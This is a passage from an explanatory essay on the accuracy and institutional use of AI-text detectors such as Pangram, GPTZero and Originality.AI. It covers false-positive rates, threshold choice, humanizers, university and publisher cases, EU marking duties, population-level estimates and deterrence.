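| Restaurant reviews, 133 words | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Amazon reviews, 80 words | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

These rates overstate how well all three products work. Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each detector and genre, choosing the one that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate on the same texts they were testing. For Pangram, this meant thresholds of 1.0 for novels and 0.002 for restaurant reviews, which a customer would have no reason to choose. With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector and genre, Pangram flagged none of the human texts and missed between 1% and 3% of the machine ones, depending on the model. Originality.AI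 flagged 0.1% of the human texts but missed up to 37% of the machine ones.

The RoBERTa classifier was useless, flagging 95% of the human texts at a threshold of 0.5. Jabarian and Imas may have read its scores backwards, because when Chambers and Kelley ran the same program or a close relative of it on Reddit posts, it flagged less than 2% of them. Reversing the scores still wouldn't make the classifier useful, since it would then flag 5% of the human texts and under 2% of the machine ones.

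On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human texts and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the genre. Pangram missed few machine-written passages except in news, where its highest miss rate was 22%, apparently two passages out of nine. GPTZero missed up to 44%. Jabarian and Imas left out Originality.AI because it returned a length error for some of these passages.

They also ran every machine text through StealthGPT, a humanizer. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts in any genre, while Originality.AI missed between 2% and 21% and GPTZero between 26% and 77%, depending on the genre. The fitted thresholds may have raised GPTZero's miss rate. Its threshold for novels and blog posts was 1.0, the top of the scale, so if the humanizer test used the same thresholds, even the slightest drop in score counted as a miss. Pangram's low miss rate doesn't hold for every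 humanizer, since Karr and colleagues found one whose output Pangram almost never flagged.

The next table shows the share of machine texts that each product missed under three policy caps. The ranges cover the four models.

| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.AI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

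GPTZero's 100% was caused by about 14 of the human texts (0.7%), which it flagged at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those texts apparently had scores at the very top of the scale, level with most of the machine texts, so no threshold could exclude them and still catch anything. With a cap of 1%, the problem disappears. An institution that compared detectors at only one cap could easily reject a good product or buy a poor one because of how a few texts scored.

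Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but it can't be tested with their data because one text in 1,992 is 0.05%, five times the cap. The human texts also come from public collections, so vendors may have trained their detectors on some of them.

They recommend a strict cap for schools because the detector would then be unlikely to flag students who use tools such as Grammarly. That doesn't follow, because a cap limits flags only on the kind of text used to set it, here text produced without any AI help. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flags human-written abstracts far more often after a chatbot has polished them. A school that permits such help would have to set its threshold using texts that include it.

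### Universities

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector after estimating in 2023 how many papers it would wrongly flag. The university had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, and at Turnitin's reported false positive rate of about 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. That estimate is a little too high, because the rate applies only to human-written papers, but even if chatbots had written a fifth of the papers, there would have been about 600 false flags. Several other American universities also moved away from automated detection in the same period, according to Do.

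A university can also do that calculation in reverse, starting with the number of false flags it would tolerate. If Vanderbilt could tolerate ten a year, its cap on the false-positive rate would be 0.013%. To be 95% confident that a detector met that cap, the university would need to run about 22,500 papers that it knew to be honest and get no flags at all. A large university may have that many papers from before ChatGPT. Smaller tests can't show that a detector meets such a strict limit. Do cites a test in which a detector gave all 160 genuine student assignments a score of zero, but its true false-positive rate could still be almost 2%, or about 1,400 papers a year at Vanderbilt.

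The risk also builds up over a degree. At a 1% false positive rate, a student who hands in 40 papers has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose ordinary style resembles a model's may get several flags while most classmates get none. A disciplinary panel could easily mistake the repeated flags for proof of cheating.

Many institutions still use detectors. The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* reports that universities use Pangram to vet student work and scientific associations use it to scan research papers. Do, who runs an education technology company, accepts a detector's verdict as a reason to ask further questions, but never as sufficient evidence of misconduct. Do also wants institutions to publish the false positive rate they assume and compare it with their own number of submissions and share of international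 students. The comparison is the more useful request, because it would force a university to find out whether the vendor's figure applies to its students.

### Editors and publishers

An editor can reject a manuscript without proving anything, so a writer can lose work over a wrong flag without a hearing. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience. A prospective client emailed her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw had written it without AI and told the client so. The client hired someone else and told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit.

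McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope of looking human. Although she is an honest writer, she now rewords her prose to satisfy a detector, much as a dishonest writer would.

According to NPR, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, and its editor, Neil Clarke, had to close submissions for a time. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with a detector but thinks some detectors could help overloaded editors who check the findings. His rule is that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." Under this rule, a writer who is falsely flagged loses at most one sale, at a magazine that has to reject most submissions anyway. But the writer never learns about the flag and so can't answer it.

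A detector's verdict can have more serious consequences once a publisher has signed a contract. In March 2026 a major publisher pulled a horror novel days before its American release, and The Atlantic reports that a Pangram result was part of the reason. Scientific publishers are adding similar checks. Pangram (2026) announced in February that its detector would screen manuscripts as part of PubShield, a set of integrity tools for scientific publishing.

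The evidence on professional texts is better than it was in 2023. NPR describes a study published in June 2026 that tested four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram detected the use of AI in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine text, and in 37 of 40 in which a person had rewritten machine text. With so few papers, the true rate for either kind could be between about 80% and 97%. Rewriting by hand evidently left enough signs of AI for Pangram to detect, though people who set out to beat a detector might do better. The four detectors often disagreed about the same paper, so a publisher and an author who use different detectors may get conflicting results.

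### Substack and selected passages

On 21 July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack built Pangram into its app. According to the company's announcement, *Against Claudefishing* (Best, 2026), readers can request a scan of any post, note or comment of more than 100 words published from that day on. Only the person who requests the scan sees the result. Writers can test their drafts before publishing, add a statement about how they work, and report and remove scans of their own writing that they believe are mistaken.

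Best, Substack's chief executive, objects to readers giving their attention to something they wrongly believe a person wrote, not to AI writing itself. Best concedes that Pangram makes mistakes and can't measure how much care went into a piece or whether the writer used AI for research. With those limits acknowledged and no penalty attached, this is one of the milder uses of a detector. Writers object that readers will punish them anyway. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* quotes the ghostwriter Alice Lemee, who fears that one false accusation can ruin a reputation almost permanently.

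In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, published two days before the launch, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) described how such an accusation can come about. He wrote that someone claimed AI had written a section of an old essay, and Pangram labelled those 300 or so words as 100% AI, with high confidence. He then submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, and Pangram labelled all of it human, also with high confidence. Cutting the flagged section into smaller pieces also removed the flag.

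A detector's result can change with the amount of text, since it has more or less evidence to go on, but more evidence should seldom reverse a "high confidence" verdict. The accuser had also picked out a passage. Someone who wants to accuse a prolific writer can keep scanning until a passage is flagged, and the error rate for a passage chosen after a search is much higher than the advertised one. A 5,000-word essay contains 16 separate 300-word passages. With a false positive rate of 0.5% per passage, the chance of at least one false flag is 8%, if the errors are independent. An archive of 50 such essays contains 800 passages and would yield about four false flags. Even at 0.02%, the rate that Pangram reports for learners' essays, about one archive in seven would yield at least one.

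Best mentions that Substack might let readers set preferences about what it recommends to them. If those preferences drew on the Pangram scores from Substack's scans, a writer could lose readers because of a false positive, even if nobody had accused them of using AI.

### Marking duties and advertised accuracy

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark machine-written text, which led them to watermark it in 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms that the duties have applied since 2 August. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

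A separate code of practice sets out how companies can meet the duties. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a simple way to show that it complies, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

Article 50 also has an exception for standard editing, for which the European Commission (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a note by the law firm William Fry, adds that translation also falls outside the duty to mark output, but that a system must mark summaries and any paraphrase that changes meaning, style or structure. On that reading, a humanizer sold in the EU would have to mark its own output. Its makers seem unlikely to do so voluntarily, because the mark would defeat the tool's purpose.

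Anthropic plans to mark more text than the law requires, including translations, so a positive watermark test can't show whether the law required the mark. Article 50 regulates AI companies and certain publishers of AI content. It doesn't determine how much weight a detector's score should carry in a dispute between a teacher and a student.

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a detector as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The resulting order forbids Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. This protects customers, but it doesn't help writers whom the detector wrongly flagged.

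Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead, because it combines both kinds of error and depends on the share of texts that are machine-written. In the example of 1,000 essays, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate.

### Estimates for whole bodies of text

Errors matter less when the question is how much machine text a collection contains. If q is the share of texts that a detector flags, then

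q = πD + (1 − π)F, and so π = (q − F) / (D − F)

A detector that is too inaccurate to judge individuals can still correctly estimate how many essays are machine-written. In the first row of the example, the detector flagged 99 of 1,000 essays, so the estimate is (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 10%, which is correct. In the third row it flagged 639, most of them wrongly, but the estimate is still (0.639 − 0.61) / (0.90 − 0.61) = 10%.

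However, the researcher has to know the error rates, and with a poor detector, a small mistake in them can greatly change the estimate. If the researcher assumed the third row's false positive rate of 61% but the true rate were 58%, the detector would flag 612 essays and the estimate would drop to under 1%. With a good detector, the danger comes from rewording. In the second row, the detector flags 39 essays, and a researcher who still assumes a detection rate of 90% would estimate the share of machine text at 3%, a third of the true share.

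However much people reword AI text, a detector's results can set a minimum for the share of texts that contain it. If the detector flags a share q of all texts and has a false positive rate of F, the true share is at least (q − F) / (1 − F), because the detection rate can't exceed 100%. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that University of Maryland researchers ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and found AI text in more than 9%. If the false positive rate was no higher than 0.5%, at least 8.5% of the articles contained AI text.

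The same data would be weak grounds for naming individual journalists. If Pangram wrongly flags one human article in 1,000, the estimate hardly changes, but about 170 human-written articles are flagged as AI. The Maryland study also found AI text in the opinion sections of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, which is closer to a claim about particular people.

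Texts from before ChatGPT make a good control, because every flag on them is a mistake. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, cites such a test on the *Pan African Review*, which had published an article arguing that detectors are biased against African writers. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024, some from 2024, and far more from 2025 and 2026. A stable bias against the magazine's house style would have produced flags in the earlier years too. But with 150 articles, the true false-positive rate could still be about 2%, and Pangram may have had the old articles in its training data, labelled as human.

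In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang and a different group of colleagues estimated the share of machine text in a whole collection without judging individual texts. Their method treats the collection's word frequencies as a mix of human and machine frequencies and finds the mix that fits best. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human reviews, 11% of machine-written reviews, and 2% of the reviews a conference receives. The best fit for that word is 10% machine text. The method combines such evidence from many words. It estimated that a model had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release.

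An estimate like this can be made without identifying individual suspects, but it requires up-to-date reference samples, because people pick up words from chatbots and newer models tend to use different words.

### Triage and evidence of process

People can also use a detector to choose what to read first. Jabarian and Imas point out that experts can recognise machine-written text but can't read everything. In the example of 1,000 essays, an expert who reads only the 99 flagged ones will find 90 of the 100 that are machine-written. If the detector flags an honest writer's essay by mistake, the only consequence is that the expert reads it more closely.

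A detector's verdict is useful only if the reader considers other evidence too. Someone who has only the text and a score of 98% will probably find reasons to agree with the score. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* describes an audit of Pangram with 2,154 samples. The auditor was fairly impressed by how well Pangram held up under attack, but still worried that people treat detectors as oracles when a result should be one element in a wider investigation.

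The other elements include drafts, a document's version history, notes, and a conversation about the argument. They are valuable because rewording the final text doesn't change them. If a review cleared eight of the nine honest students in the example and mistakenly cleared five of the 90 guilty ones, 85 of the 86 remaining students would be guilty, compared with 90 of 99 before the review.

Process evidence also has drawbacks. A student can copy out a chatbot's essay by hand, and software could fake a plausible edit history. Honest people who write on paper or delete their drafts have nothing to show. A school that wants to rely on drafts has to tell students to keep them before anyone is suspected, and it shouldn't treat missing drafts as an admission of guilt. A conversation about the essay is harder to fake, but it takes time and is hardest on learners who write better than they speak.

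### Deterrence and penalties

One argument for detectors is that they can deter cheating without catching everyone. Even a 30% chance of being caught may be enough to stop someone from handing in a chatbot's essay if the penalty is severe. Whitcomb argues on moral grounds that passing off AI writing as one's own is fraud. If nobody checks, honest students also have to compete with classmates who did none of the work.

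But false positives weaken the deterrent. An honest student risks a flag with probability F and a cheating student with probability D, so if every flag led to a penalty L, honesty would reduce the expected loss by only

(D − F) × L

For the first detector in the example, D − F is 0.89. With the TOEFL rate as F, it falls to 0.29, because the learner may well be flagged whether or not a machine wrote the essay. Rewording can even make the difference negative. The detectors in the 2023 study flagged the TOEFL essays far more often than the fake admission essays that ChatGPT had revised once, so a learner judged by those detectors was at greater risk of being flagged for honest work than for a reworded machine-written essay.

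There is little direct evidence on whether detection deters anyone. In the surveys cited by Do, direct copying from chatbots rose fourfold while detectors were in use, although it might have risen more without them.

Penalties based on a score alone were indefensible with the detectors of 2023. The argument from detector error has since become weaker for long, unedited texts. If the false positive rate really is one in 10,000, then 99.9% of the flags in the example are correct, and schools discipline students on worse evidence than that. But no vendor has shown such a rate for every school's own students, and even an accurate flag can't show whether the student used a chatbot in a way the rules allow. The accused student also can't cross-examine a score from a private company's classifier, whereas a witness or a copied source would give them something to dispute.

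A further objection is that people who know how to disguise a text by rewording it mostly escape, so the penalties fall on those who copied carelessly and on honest writers whom the detector misjudges. Detection may still be worthwhile against careless copying, which seems to be common, but it is a poor way to find the most determined cheats.

### Rules that depend on an unaltered text

Rewording undermines a detector most when writers know their text will be tested, can test it themselves before handing it in, and face no other check. This is true of a ban on machine-written text that is enforced only by a detector, and of any scheme that certifies writing as human because it got a clean score, since successful rewording also produces a clean score. The problem is hard to avoid. For example, Substack's option to scan drafts helps honest writers find false positives before their readers do,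 but it also lets dishonest writers revise until their text is no longer flagged.

Detection works better against people who have no reason to disguise machine-written text or won't bother to, such as those who flood a magazine with unedited submissions. It also works better when it can draw on evidence outside the text, such as supervised writing, drafts or an AI company's own records (which have weaknesses of their own).

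A fall in flags may mean that fewer people are using chatbots or that more of them are hiding it, so an overseer who relies on flags can also lose track of whether the oversight is working. Reagle, a teacher, writes in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* that after a year of enforcing a policy on AI misuse, it was unclear whether the policy had worked or had only made students better at concealment. The drawbacks were easier to measure. An unprecedented number of students dropped the courses in the first week, after hearing the policy, and the spring evaluations were the lowest Reagle had received since 2019. Reagle called the situation untenable and decided, with regret, to rely less on written assignments.
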